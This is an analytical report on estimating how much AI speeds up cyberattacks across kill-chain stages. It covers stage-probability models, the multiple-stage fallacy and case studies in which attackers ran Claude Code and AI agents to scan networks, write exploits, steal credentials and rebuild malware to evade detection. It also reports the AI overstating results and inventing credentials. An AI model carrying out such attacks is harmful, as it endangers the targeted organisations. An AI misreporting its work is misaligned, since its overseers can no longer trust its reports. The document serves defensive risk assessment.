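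Weaponisation is hard for victims to see for the same reason. Anthropic's September cases include a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that used AI to examine the software of network equipment around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. Finding one can take an expert months, so this suggests a large gain, although possible flaws are not all real and some may be useless to an attacker. Another group found a method that worked against an AI vendor and tried it, with small changes, on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. This is throughput uplift, and each company would have seen only one attempt.

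Microsoft puts the median time between the discovery of a flaw "in the wild" and its weaponisation at under 24 hours. It also reports that between November 2025 and May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed more than 110 flaws as known to be under attack, most of them within a week of disclosure. The agency's list leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, so it cannot show how long a typical flaw goes unexploited. Neither figure separates attackers who had AI from those who did not.

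Google's investigators have a similar problem, because what they report about AI will lean towards uses that leave evidence on the victim's machines. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, mentions highly personalised social engineering and malware that tries to avoid detection by querying a language model while it runs. Investigators can find this kind of malware's use of AI because it has to contact the model and may leave traces of doing so. An attacker who uses AI to write ordinary malware leaves no such traces.

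### Frequent use is not uplift

Figures for how often attackers use AI do not measure how much it helps them. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, up 56 per cent in a year, which implies about one in six the year before. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, roughly a million more than the average for all breaches. But a breach might count as AI-enabled if the attacker only had AI correct the spelling in an email, and the victim may be unable to tell whether AI was used. The cost comparison does not isolate the effect of AI either. A fairer one would compare malicious breaches with and without AI at companies of similar size, because attackers may use AI more against large companies, whose breaches cost more anyway.

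In Anthropic's records, 67 per cent of accounts asked for help with writing malware. Some of them could certainly have written it without AI, or downloaded something similar. Verizon and Anthropic jointly analysed how attackers use AI, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster or more often. AI may still have provided capability uplift, because a technique that is common among professionals may be new to a beginner.

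The Verizon figures and those of Guru and colleagues come from nearly the same data. As the blogger jcmunera (2026) notes in *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, Verizon's analysis covers 793 people who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Guru and colleagues extended it by a month. An analyst who counted both as evidence that attackers mainly use AI for well-known techniques would count the same accounts twice.

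It is also a mistake to dismiss a use because it is rare. If a few dozen people ask AI for help with lateral movement and most of them could not have done it themselves, that may matter more than hundreds of requests for slightly better malware. The value of AI help also depends on the stage. Based on the cost shares in the Google survey, help with weaponisation is worth far more to an attacker than help with installation.

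In its September report, Anthropic tries to measure uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it compares the attacker with an imagined one who has no AI. For instance, its investigators judge that campaigns against so many victims would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. They may well be right, since they have seen the attackers' instructions to the model. A stronger test would compare one gang's victims and timings before and after it adopted AI, which would require data from both the AI company and the victims.

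The companies also have a commercial interest in how they describe the threat. Microsoft advises defenders to invest in AI-based defences, which it sells. Its numbers may still be right, but the "days to minutes" claim deserves more scrutiny than a figure published with its method.

### Which stage AI speeds up most

The sources differ on where AI helps attackers. Microsoft puts the greatest gain in speed after the break-in. Verizon mentions help with choosing targets, getting a foothold, researching flaws and writing malware, all of which come before or during the break-in. Mandiant stresses social engineering and malware. Guru and colleagues find AI most often in preparation, but associate the highest risk with its use inside networks.

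Anthropic's own publications also differ in emphasis. In June the company reported that expertise in writing exploits for disclosed flaws had largely stopped being a bottleneck. In September it argued that many commentators focus too much on exploits, and that the risk from AI is more pronounced across the whole chain. Both can be true, because a bottleneck can disappear at one stage while attackers gain speed at all the others. But a defender who read only the June publication would probably start in a different place from one who read only the September publication.

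The sources disagree partly because they draw on different evidence and cover different periods. Verizon's analysis of how attackers use AI ends in February 2026, while the GTG-50014 cases come from a period that runs to August 2026, when AI agents could do much more on their own. The sources also measure different things, such as how many attackers use AI, how they got in, or how long a step took. None of them includes timings for every stage with and without AI, so nobody can yet rank the stages by how much AI speeds them up.

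The evidence that AI speeds up attackers is strongest for weaponisation, where laboratory tests and incident records agree, and second strongest for work inside the network. Evasion is the most common use of AI, but the records contain almost nothing on how much time it saves. Percentages in the second column of the table below are shares of the 832 accounts unless stated otherwise.

| Stage | How often attackers use AI | Documented speed or effect | Strength of the evidence |
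|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | No overall rate; Verizon lists choosing targets among the uses | About 30 companies attacked in four days by one group | Weak, because victims rarely see this stage |
| Weaponisation | 69% developed capabilities | Exploits for disclosed flaws in hours instead of weeks; more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Good for use, fairly good for speed |
| Delivery | Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6% over the year | Up to 54% of people click, against about 12% | Moderate; a peak against a typical value |
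| Exploitation | No rate | Exploited applications rose from 15% to 24% of incidents | Good for the growth, weak for AI's part in it |
| Installation and evading defences | 84.4% for evasion | None measured | Good for use, very weak for effect |
| Command and control | No rate; requests grew among specialised attackers | None measured | Weak |
| Moving through the network | 6.5% for lateral movement | "Days to minutes"; about three hours from one token to full control | Moderate; two kinds of source agree, but neither has a baseline without AI |
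| Stealing data | 55.9% for collecting data, some of it probably malware written in advance | Hours from first access to bulk theft | Weak to moderate; a few selected cases |

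## Combining the stages into one estimate

The analyst has separate evidence for each stage and needs one estimate for the whole attack. The cost shares from Google's survey leave out the chance that a stage fails. To include it, the analyst multiplies the stages' chances of success instead of adding their costs.

### Multiplying the stages

If an attacker must complete every stage, the chance that the attack succeeds is

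*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Suppose the intruder's price list gets past the bakery's mail filter half the time. The flour buyer opens one in five of the lists that get through, and the back door then works nine times in ten. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9 per cent.

The probability for each stage should be conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. A message good enough to fool the filter is probably also better than average at fooling a person, so the chance that the buyer opens an average booby-trapped list would be too low an estimate.

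Under this formula, AI help at a stage with chance *p* can multiply the attack's overall chance of success by at most 1/*p*. An AI system that writes irresistible emails could raise the buyer's 0.2 to 1, and the overall chance from 9 to 45 per cent, a fivefold gain. One that perfects the back door could only raise 0.9 to 1, and the overall chance from 9 to 10 per cent.

This ranking of stages can differ from the ranking by time saved. AI help with the back door may save the intruder the most time, but it adds almost nothing to the chance of success if the back door nearly always works without it.

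### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of succeeding at each ATT&CK tactic the attack requires.

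The baseline estimate assumed attackers with no useful AI and drew on incident data, police reports and security companies' figures. In one scenario, ten skilled ransomware crews each make 200 attempts a year on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Of these attempts, 6.4 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $102 million a year.

Nobody has measured how AI changes each of these numbers, so the estimates come from experts. They were asked roughly this question: if an AI system can solve a certain hacking challenge, what is the attacker's chance of success at this stage with its help? The challenges came from two public collections, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 security experts invited answered for the ransomware scenario. Each gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them.

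Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculating the result each time, to produce a spread of possible answers. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the whole procedure.

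With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase is much less certain. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

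Some of the challenges also poorly matched the stages they were used to estimate. Murray and colleagues used cryptography puzzles to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations because they had nothing better. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Sharing out the credit

When AI helps at several stages, the analyst may want to know how much of the gain came from each. Suppose AI raises the chance that the flour buyer opens the price list from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that the back door works from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of getting through both stages rises from 0.08 to 0.64.

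The credit each improvement gets depends on which comes first. If the emails improve first, they add 0.24 and the back door then adds 0.32. If the back door improves first, it adds 0.08 and the emails then add 0.48. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount an improvement adds over all possible orders. It is 0.36 for the emails and 0.20 for the back door, so the emails get 64 per cent of the credit.

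Murray and colleagues apply the method to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and make the order irrelevant. The emails multiply the chance of success by four and the back door multiplies it by two, whichever comes first. Multiplying by four is two doublings and multiplying by two is one, so the emails get two-thirds of the credit and the back door one-third. A stage where AI makes the attacker worse gets a negative share. Ignoring minus signs, the shares add up to 100 per cent even if the total gain is tiny, so a stage with 60 per cent of the credit may have hardly changed.

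Five tactics had the most influence across the nine scenarios: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher access rights, lateral movement, and the final disruption, which ATT&CK calls Impact. (The paper's summary leaves out access rights and lateral movement.) However, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Getting in was among the most important tactics in many scenarios but had a negative share in others, and AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

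Some of the negative shares may be artefacts. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even when they expected little change.

The list of five also partly reflects how Murray and colleagues set up the models. To save the experts' time, they did not ask about any stage with a baseline chance of 85 per cent or more, and in the ransomware scenario only the five listed tactics started below that level. They fixed reconnaissance and tool preparation at 100 per cent, on the grounds that an attack never starts without them, and gave evading defences no separate entry. Developing malware and evading defences are the two most common broad uses of AI in Anthropic's records, but the model for this scenario could not credit AI's help with either one separately. Better malware would appear as a higher chance of running malicious code, or as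 more attempts.

### One attack, two answers

AI companies use different terms to define the point at which a model needs extra safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate these definitions into a common unit, expected harm in dollars per year. This required the probability that an organised criminal group with AI help takes over a company's network.

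Anterola and colleagues estimated the probability of completing the whole attack in two ways. Multiplying the success probabilities of the stages gave 0.084. Counting complete runs gave 0.60, because Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's corporate cyber range in six of ten attempts. They treat these as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

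The table shows their stage values and two columns calculated from them. The last column assumes that the attacker can try each stage twice and that the second try is independent of the first.

| Stage | Chance | Largest possible gain | Chance with two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| Getting in | 0.60 | 1.7 times | 0.84 |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 | 2 times | 0.75 |
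| Gaining higher access rights | 0.70 | 1.4 times | 0.91 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 1.5 times | 0.88 |
| Collecting data | 0.90 | 1.1 times | 0.99 |
| Copying data out | 0.85 | 1.2 times | 0.98 |
| Final disruption | 0.80 | 1.25 times | 0.96 |
| Whole attack | 0.084 | 12 times | 0.47 |

The stage values are the baseline without AI from the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues, so the 0.084 describes human crews attacking small firms with basic defences. It is higher than the original 0.064 only because Anterola and colleagues left out two stages, exploring the network (0.85) and command and control (0.90).

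The 0.60 comes from AISI's undefended network, whereas the 0.50 chance of running malicious code is no higher partly because antivirus software and detection tools sometimes catch the code.

The two figures also cover different parts of the attack. The range starts after the break-in, and its goal is to copy data out of a protected database, so the first and last uncertain stages in the table do not apply. Without them, the product rises to 0.17, and the gap shrinks from sevenfold to about 3.5-fold. The five remaining stages have a typical chance of success of 0.70. If it were 0.90, the product would be about 0.60, so a modest improvement at every stage would close the gap. These figures are not enough to determine whether that improvement would come from the AI or from the absence of defenders.

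Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they took the stage values from ransomware attacks and applied them to a different goal, but they do not mention that the values describe attackers without AI. Their harm calculation assumes that criminals already succeed in half of such attacks without AI, so if 0.084 were the success rate with AI, AI would be cutting attackers' success rate to about a sixth.

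They used 0.60 for their totals and estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in additional harm if anyone could use it. Using 0.084 instead would lower the total to about $52 billion. The difference is fairly small because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, for which they did not use the range results. Both totals are far above their $1 billion benchmark. The choice between 0.084 and 0.60 would matter much more to a company estimating its own risk of a takeover.

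### Stages that depend on one another

Even when the stage probabilities are for the right attacker and the right network, multiplying them gives the wrong estimate if the analyst ignores how the stages are related. Suppose half of all intruders are experts who succeed at each stage nine times in ten, and the other half are beginners who succeed one time in ten. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying that across three stages gives 0.125. The true figure is 0.365, because the experts get through all three stages about 73 per cent of the time. Nearly everyone who reaches the third stage is an expert, so the average chance of success there is about 0.89, not 0.5.

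AI probably makes this problem worse, since the same model may carry out every stage. If the model does well at the first few, the analyst should raise the estimates for the rest.

The formula can handle dependence because the chance of success at each stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, but these chances are hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to estimate each one assuming only that the previous stage had succeeded. This works if nobody can reach a stage without completing all the earlier ones, but, as critics of the kill chain point out, real attackers skip stages. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglected the correlation between stages.

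Dependence between stages can also lower the attack's overall chance of success. An intruder who sets off an alarm while getting in has completed the stage but will find the next one harder. Murray and colleagues count each stage as either a success or a failure, so their models cannot represent this effect.

### Second tries and other ways in

If a single try at an attack succeeds with probability 0.084, at least one of ten independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.916¹⁰, or about 0.58, which is close to 0.60. This only illustrates how much retries matter. Anterola and colleagues do not offer it as an explanation, and it does not describe the runs on the range, where each of the ten counted separately.

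Retries within a run are a more likely cause of a high completion rate. An AI with a budget of 100 million tokens can go back to a failed step and try something else without restarting the attack. A second independent try at every stage would raise the chance of completing the attack from 0.084 to 0.47, as the table shows, while a second try at the whole attack would raise it only to 0.16.

But retries are rarely independent. If the AI lacks the skill for a step, ten attempts may fail for the same reason, and on a defended network each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. The estimates may also already include some retries, in which case adding them again would count those retries twice. Murray and colleagues asked for one figure covering every use of a tactic in the attack, and the figure for running malicious code is 0.50 partly because an attacker whose first method fails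 can try another.

The estimate should also specify what the attacker is repeating. A crew that attacks ten bakeries once each has a 58 per cent chance of breaking into at least one, but the chance for any particular bakery is still 8.4 per cent.

Alternative routes have a similar effect. If an intruder can get in through an email with chance 0.4 or through a flaw in the website with chance 0.6, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.6 × 0.4), or 0.76. Anterola and colleagues give this formula for entry, but the value in their table covers only the website route, because the ransomware crews in the original scenario got in only by exploiting flaws. Using 0.76 would raise the product from 0.084 to 0.106.

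Counting alternative routes can also lead an analyst to overestimate the attacker's chance of success. Ten routes with a chance of 0.1 each give a combined chance of about 0.65 if the routes are independent, but if all ten depend on the same weak password, the real chance may be close to 0.1. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about this kind of overestimate.

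### The multiple-stage fallacy

The opposite error, the *multiple stage fallacy*, is better known. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and so about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75 per cent, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the fallacy.

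Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy", attributes it to three mistakes. People forget that the probability of each later stage should assume the earlier ones succeeded, they overlook alternative routes, and they prefer middling probabilities because these feel safest. The third mistake lets anybody make an event look nearly impossible by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky recommends not multiplying stage probabilities at all.

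Attack models are prone to the third mistake because the analyst chooses the number of stages. AISI's corporate range has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. An analyst who cautiously guessed that the AI had a 0.9 chance of passing each milestone would predict that it finishes 39 per cent of the time. Guessing 0.9 for each step instead would give 3 per cent. To finish six times in ten, the AI needs a chance of about 0.98 at every step, which would seem reckless as a guess.

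The ransomware estimates may have the same weakness. The uncertain stages all have values between 0.5 and 0.9. For running malicious code, Murray and colleagues estimated 0.50, with a range from 0.20 to 0.90. They had little data on failed attacks, which criminals do not publish and victims often do not notice.

Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen people, and Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, though he agreed that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after several surprises. He also pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it does better than guessing the final figure directly.

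Kaufman's example shows that the product is safe to use when every rate is measured on the same set of attacks. Suppose a company tests itself with 1,000 fake phishing messages. Staff open 200, the program runs on 100 of their computers, and the testers reach the customer database from 40 of those. The rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and their product is 0.04, which matches the 40 in 1,000 observed. This holds for any number of stages. The fallacy can arise when rates are guessed or come from different attackers and networks, as in most estimates for AI-enabled attacks.

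### What to report instead of one number

An analyst should report a range, and say whose attack it describes. The estimates so far look less contradictory side by side:

| Estimate | Attacker and target | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, baseline | Crews without AI, small firms with basic defences | 6.4% |
| Murray and colleagues, with the best AI of October 2025 | Same crews and firms | Most likely 1.6%, range 0.4% to 15% |
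| Anterola and colleagues, product of stages | Same as the first row, with two stages left out | 8.4% |
| AISI, whole runs | Mythos Preview, already inside an undefended network, 100 million tokens | 60%, range 26% to 88% |

The last range is the usual 95 per cent interval for six successes in ten. The other runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulation, which used the simulated experts' estimates.

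The lower figure with AI in the first two rows does not mean that AI makes the crews worse, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 6.4 per cent is the product of the most likely values for each stage. The 1.6 per cent is the most common result when all the values vary at random, and most such combinations include at least one stage that goes badly. A fair comparison needs the same calculation with and without AI. Multiplying the most likely values with AI gives about 11 per cent, or 3.7 per cent if the simulation also counted the victim's decision to pay.

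The ratio between two such figures is often more reliable than either figure, because part of the error cancels out if both leave out the same alternative route or the same antivirus software. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend their results more for comparing risks than for estimating their size. The analyst should also name the stage that affects the estimate most. Anterola and colleagues varied their values for lateral movement from 0.50 to 0.80 and for copying data out from 0.70 to 0.95. The product ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, so those two stages alone could not have explained the gap between the product and 0.60.

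For whole runs, Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts in advance, and to report an interval. They would require extra safeguards once a model's completion rate on AISI's corporate range is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the interval's lower end is above zero. They intended this rule to stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter, but with their method any success puts the lower end above zero, so one completed run in ten would trigger the safeguards. If the lower end had to exceed 5 per cent, it would take three completed runs in ten.

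A single combined estimate is suspect if it changes a lot when the analyst merges two stages and estimates them as one, or if nearly every stage has a round, middling value with no source. The analyst can also check the estimate against an independently measured total.

Murray and colleagues made such a comparison. Scaling up their ransomware scenario to all crews gave about $600 million a year in ransoms, while Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The comparison supports the scenario's estimate of how many attacks succeed each year, but it is only weak evidence about the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Two of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts a year started from the number of successful attacks and assumed that about one in ten attempts succeeds. With a lower assumed success rate, those calculations would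 have produced more attempts and almost the same total in ransoms.

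## Checking what the stages miss when AI links them

Estimating AI's contribution stage by stage assumes that whatever AI adds will appear in at least one stage. The strongest criticism of kill chains since attackers began using AI is that much of the gain may come from linking the stages. An AI system can decide what to do next, run many attacks at once and start each step as soon as the last one ends, even if it does no single step better than a person would. Security analysts call this coordination "orchestration", whether a person or an AI does it.

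### How a gain can miss every stage

Suppose each of the seven stages of the bakery attack takes two hours of work. The intruder has a day job and does one stage each evening, so the attack lasts about six days. An AI that also needs two hours per stage but works without breaks finishes in 14 hours. The bakery then has about a tenth as much time to notice the attack, but an analyst who compares the stages one by one will find no difference.

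The AI can also attack many bakeries at once. If a person is needed for only two of the 14 hours, to choose the target and approve the risky moves, the human effort that used to go into one attack now covers seven.

Good decisions are harder to see in the success rate for each stage. Suppose an intruder inside the network of a large bakery chain can reach ten machines, one of which leads to the recipe they want. An attempt on any of them works nine times in ten. An intruder who tries them in random order will attack five or six on average before reaching the right one, and each attempt may set off an alarm. An AI that works out from the staff list which machine to try first needs to attack only one. The success rate for lateral movement is 90 per cent in both cases, so it doesn't show that the AI chose its target better.

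AISI's cyber ranges test whether an AI can decide what to do next, since it has to find its own way through 32 steps. But they score one attack on one network, so an AI that can run 30 attacks at once scores no higher for it.

### GTG-1002

The best-known case of AI orchestration is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases. Its operators connected Claude Code to publicly available security-testing software.

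Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The table combines that account with MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the ATT&CK entry on the case.

| Part of the attack | What the AI did | What people did |
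|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little or nothing | Picked the organisations and set up the system |
| Reconnaissance | Scanned the targets, listed their services and mapped their networks | Little |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit for it and used it | Approved the move from scouting to attacking |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Approved the use of stolen credentials |
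| Collecting data | Searched databases and picked out what was sensitive | Little |
| Copying data out | Summarised what it had found | Reviewed the summary and decided what to take |

The AI also kept written records throughout, including which credentials it had collected and how far each attack had got.

If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's percentage describes the share of tasks, not the hours saved. The increase would still be large, and it would not require the AI to be better than a person at any stage.

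The AI often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors hinder the attacker more in a linked attack than in a single task, because the next step starts from the false result.

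Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators, and thought existing detection tools would probably catch the freely available software the group had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could.

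Tentler's objection is somewhat weaker now that AI models can complete AISI's corporate range without help. But the first model to do so came roughly seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. The campaign's few successes among 30 targets, with people approving the important steps, are about what one would expect from a fairly unreliable AI given many attempts.

Beaumont's objection still stands. MITRE's entry cites Anthropic's report for every technique, so it is not independent confirmation. Nobody can check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent without the logs, which Anthropic holds.

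Outside evidence is better for a campaign against Mexican government bodies. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* describes material that Gambit Security recovered from the attackers. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, examined more than 350 items from the part of the campaign that involved a water utility, mostly attack scripts written by AI and logs of the attackers' exchanges with it. Dragos concluded that Claude had done most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish.

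Dragos found that AI had created no new techniques for attacking industrial systems. But Claude identified a management interface for industrial equipment as a valuable target and helped plan a way to reach it, though the attackers never got through to the control systems. An analyst who listed only the techniques would record nothing unusual and would miss that the AI had identified the target.

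### The same techniques, a different risk

Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, although its 30 techniques, spread across 13 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. They attribute the difference to the group's scaffolding, the software that let the AI model use tools and carry out many steps in a row. Access to such tools was not enough by itself to make an account high-risk, since 80 per cent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and the interface an account used made no difference to its risk.

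This comparison is weak evidence that orchestration made GTG-1002 dangerous, because none of the score's three parts (threat, vulnerability and impact) measures orchestration. A state-backed group that used an AI agent and broke into government bodies would score high on all three, even if people had made every decision. To isolate the effect of orchestration, Guru and colleagues would have to compare groups that have similar aims and skill but differ in whether they let the AI choose the next step.

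MITRE's record of the campaign differs from Anthropic's. It has 26 entries, counting sub-techniques, mostly for familiar work such as scanning, listing accounts and searching databases. Guru and colleagues single out three techniques as signs that the AI was operating inside networks: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting internal services, and packing up stolen data. MITRE's list includes none of these, and it has no techniques from the lateral movement tactic, although MITRE writes in its summary that the AI moved laterally.

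MITRE's entry comes closest to describing orchestration in a note on one technique, the use of compromised servers. According to the note, the servers let the attackers coordinate several tools at once and keep track of the operation between sessions. Analysts comparing GTG-1002 with other campaigns would probably copy only the technique numbers into a spreadsheet and lose this information.

### GTG-20006

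In September 2026 Anthropic described a case in which the kill chain stages left out a loop. The case was GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers.

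Espionage groups have usually built a tool, used it until defenders learned to recognise it, and then had to spend time and money building another. GTG-20006 used AI agents for much of this work. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If one had, they modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use again. People mainly stepped in to improve the workflow.

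Suppose defenders need ten days to recognise each version of a tool, and the group's programmers need five days to replace it. The group then has a working tool two-thirds of the time. If AI cuts the replacement time to an hour, the group has a working tool almost all the time. The new version need not be better than the old one, so a test of the AI's skill at writing malware would not reveal the change.

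The seven-stage model cannot represent this loop because it has no path from a later stage back to weaponisation. Hutchins and colleagues considered attackers who change their tools and return, but treated each return as a new intrusion. They also assumed that changing everything between attempts was expensive. If that assumption is wrong, defences that rely on recognising reused tools would be weakened most.

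In ATT&CK, the loop would appear as developing malware and disguising code. Users of most of the 832 accounts asked for help with both, including many who posed little risk. A stage-by-stage analysis of GTG-20006 would find AI at nearly every stage, since the group also used it to build lists of targets, run its phishing operation, keep its access to compromised accounts, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. But the analysis would not show the link that let the group recover from being caught.

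Anthropic does not report how long the rebuilding took or how often the rebuilt tools worked against real victims. It says that capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can deploy them, "at least in theory". The agents also tested the malware against known security products, which is easier than hiding the theft of an embassy's mailboxes from an analyst.

### Does ATT&CK need an entry for orchestration?

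Guru and colleagues say that ATT&CK has no identifier for the behaviour that sets the most dangerous attackers apart. The behaviours they list are AI linking the stages of an attack by itself, deciding in real time where to go next, selecting targets, and acting with no human involvement. They propose new categories that apply across the existing tactics and mark how an attacker chains techniques together. In June 2026 they were discussing this with MITRE.

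They noticed the gap by reading individual cases closely, especially GTG-1002. They could not have found it in their own dataset, because they matched everything the accounts did to ATT&CK, so the data left out any behaviour without an ATT&CK identifier.

MITRE had already begun to add AI to the catalogue. Version 19, from April 2026, included GTG-1002 as a campaign. Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026) notes that version 19 also gained techniques for querying public AI services and generating content, and a piece of malware that queries a language model while it runs. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* shows that the additions in the current version, 20, include direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI system instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. These additions cover attacks on AI rather than attacks that AI directs. Version 20 has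 the same 15 tactics for company networks as version 19, and MITRE mentions no category for orchestration in its release notes.

MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, does not fill the gap. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that it covers attacks on AI-enabled systems. One ATLAS technique, *Deploy AI Agent*, comes close. According to insidejob's copy of the entry, it concerns attackers who launch an AI agent inside the victim's environment and give it tools and a goal. But GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on its own machine and attacked from there.

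MITRE has a reasonable argument for leaving orchestration out. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) summarises it as a focus on behaviour rather than tools, since AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. ATT&CK also never had an entry for a human team leader who decides which machine to attack next. The gap therefore predates AI, but it mattered less when a person always made those decisions, because a person can attend to only so many networks at a time.

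Still, ATT&CK already lists activity that happens entirely on the attacker's side, such as obtaining an AI tool, so MITRE could add orchestration. But a technique called "AI orchestration" would soon apply to a large share of attacks, and would then distinguish them no better than defence evasion, which 84 per cent of the accounts used. It would probably be more useful to describe each campaign by how much the AI decided, how many targets it handled at once, and where people had to approve its actions. Analysts could then compare campaigns that used the same techniques.

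### Is the kill chain obsolete?

Some security companies go further. Tom Kellermann, a vice-president at Trend Micro's TrendAI, argues that defences based on a linear kill chain no longer work against AI-driven attacks, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Trend Micro’s AI Cyber Warning* (2026). Attackers use AI to change their methods mid-attack, switch their command-and-control servers quickly, and stay in compromised systems for the long term instead of stealing data and leaving. Kellermann wants defenders to use automated tools that suppress intrusions continuously. Trend Micro sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in that advice.

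Two of these three changes affect particular stages. An attacker who switches servers quickly is still at the command-and-control stage, and one who stays for the long term has to complete installation or find another way to keep access. Long-term infiltration is also not new, since Hutchins and colleagues built their model around groups that stay for years.

The main reply is that the stages still have to happen. However quickly an AI works, it cannot copy the recipe before it has some access to the bakery's network. In GTG-1002 the AI scouted, broke in, collected credentials and searched for data in roughly the order the kill chain lists, and Anthropic described the campaign phase by phase. A kill chain is still a good way to describe what one intrusion requires.

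But the reply doesn't justify every use of the model. If the AI tries another route within minutes of a failure, blocking one step may only delay the attack, as critics had already said of human attackers. Defenders also have less time to work out which stage the intruder has reached.

The model also describes one intrusion, while an AI-run campaign may consist of dozens. GTG-1002 broke into only a small number of its roughly 30 targets. Something stopped the attack at the rest, which fits the 2011 paper's model, but the group could still count the campaign as a success. An attacker with an independent one in ten chance at each of 30 organisations gets into at least one of them 96 per cent of the time. A kill chain for one target leaves out this overall chance of a breach, which is the most important number for a government or an insurer concerned with all 30.

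DeBolt, an executive at the security company Intel 471, asks in the sponsored article *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack* (2026) where AI gives attackers enough leverage to change the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. That question is more useful than whether the kill chain is dead. A stage analysis handles cost fairly well but needs additions to cover speed and scale.

### Signs that the analysis is missing something

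An analyst can check for missing orchestration with evidence that incident responders usually have. These signs should raise suspicion:

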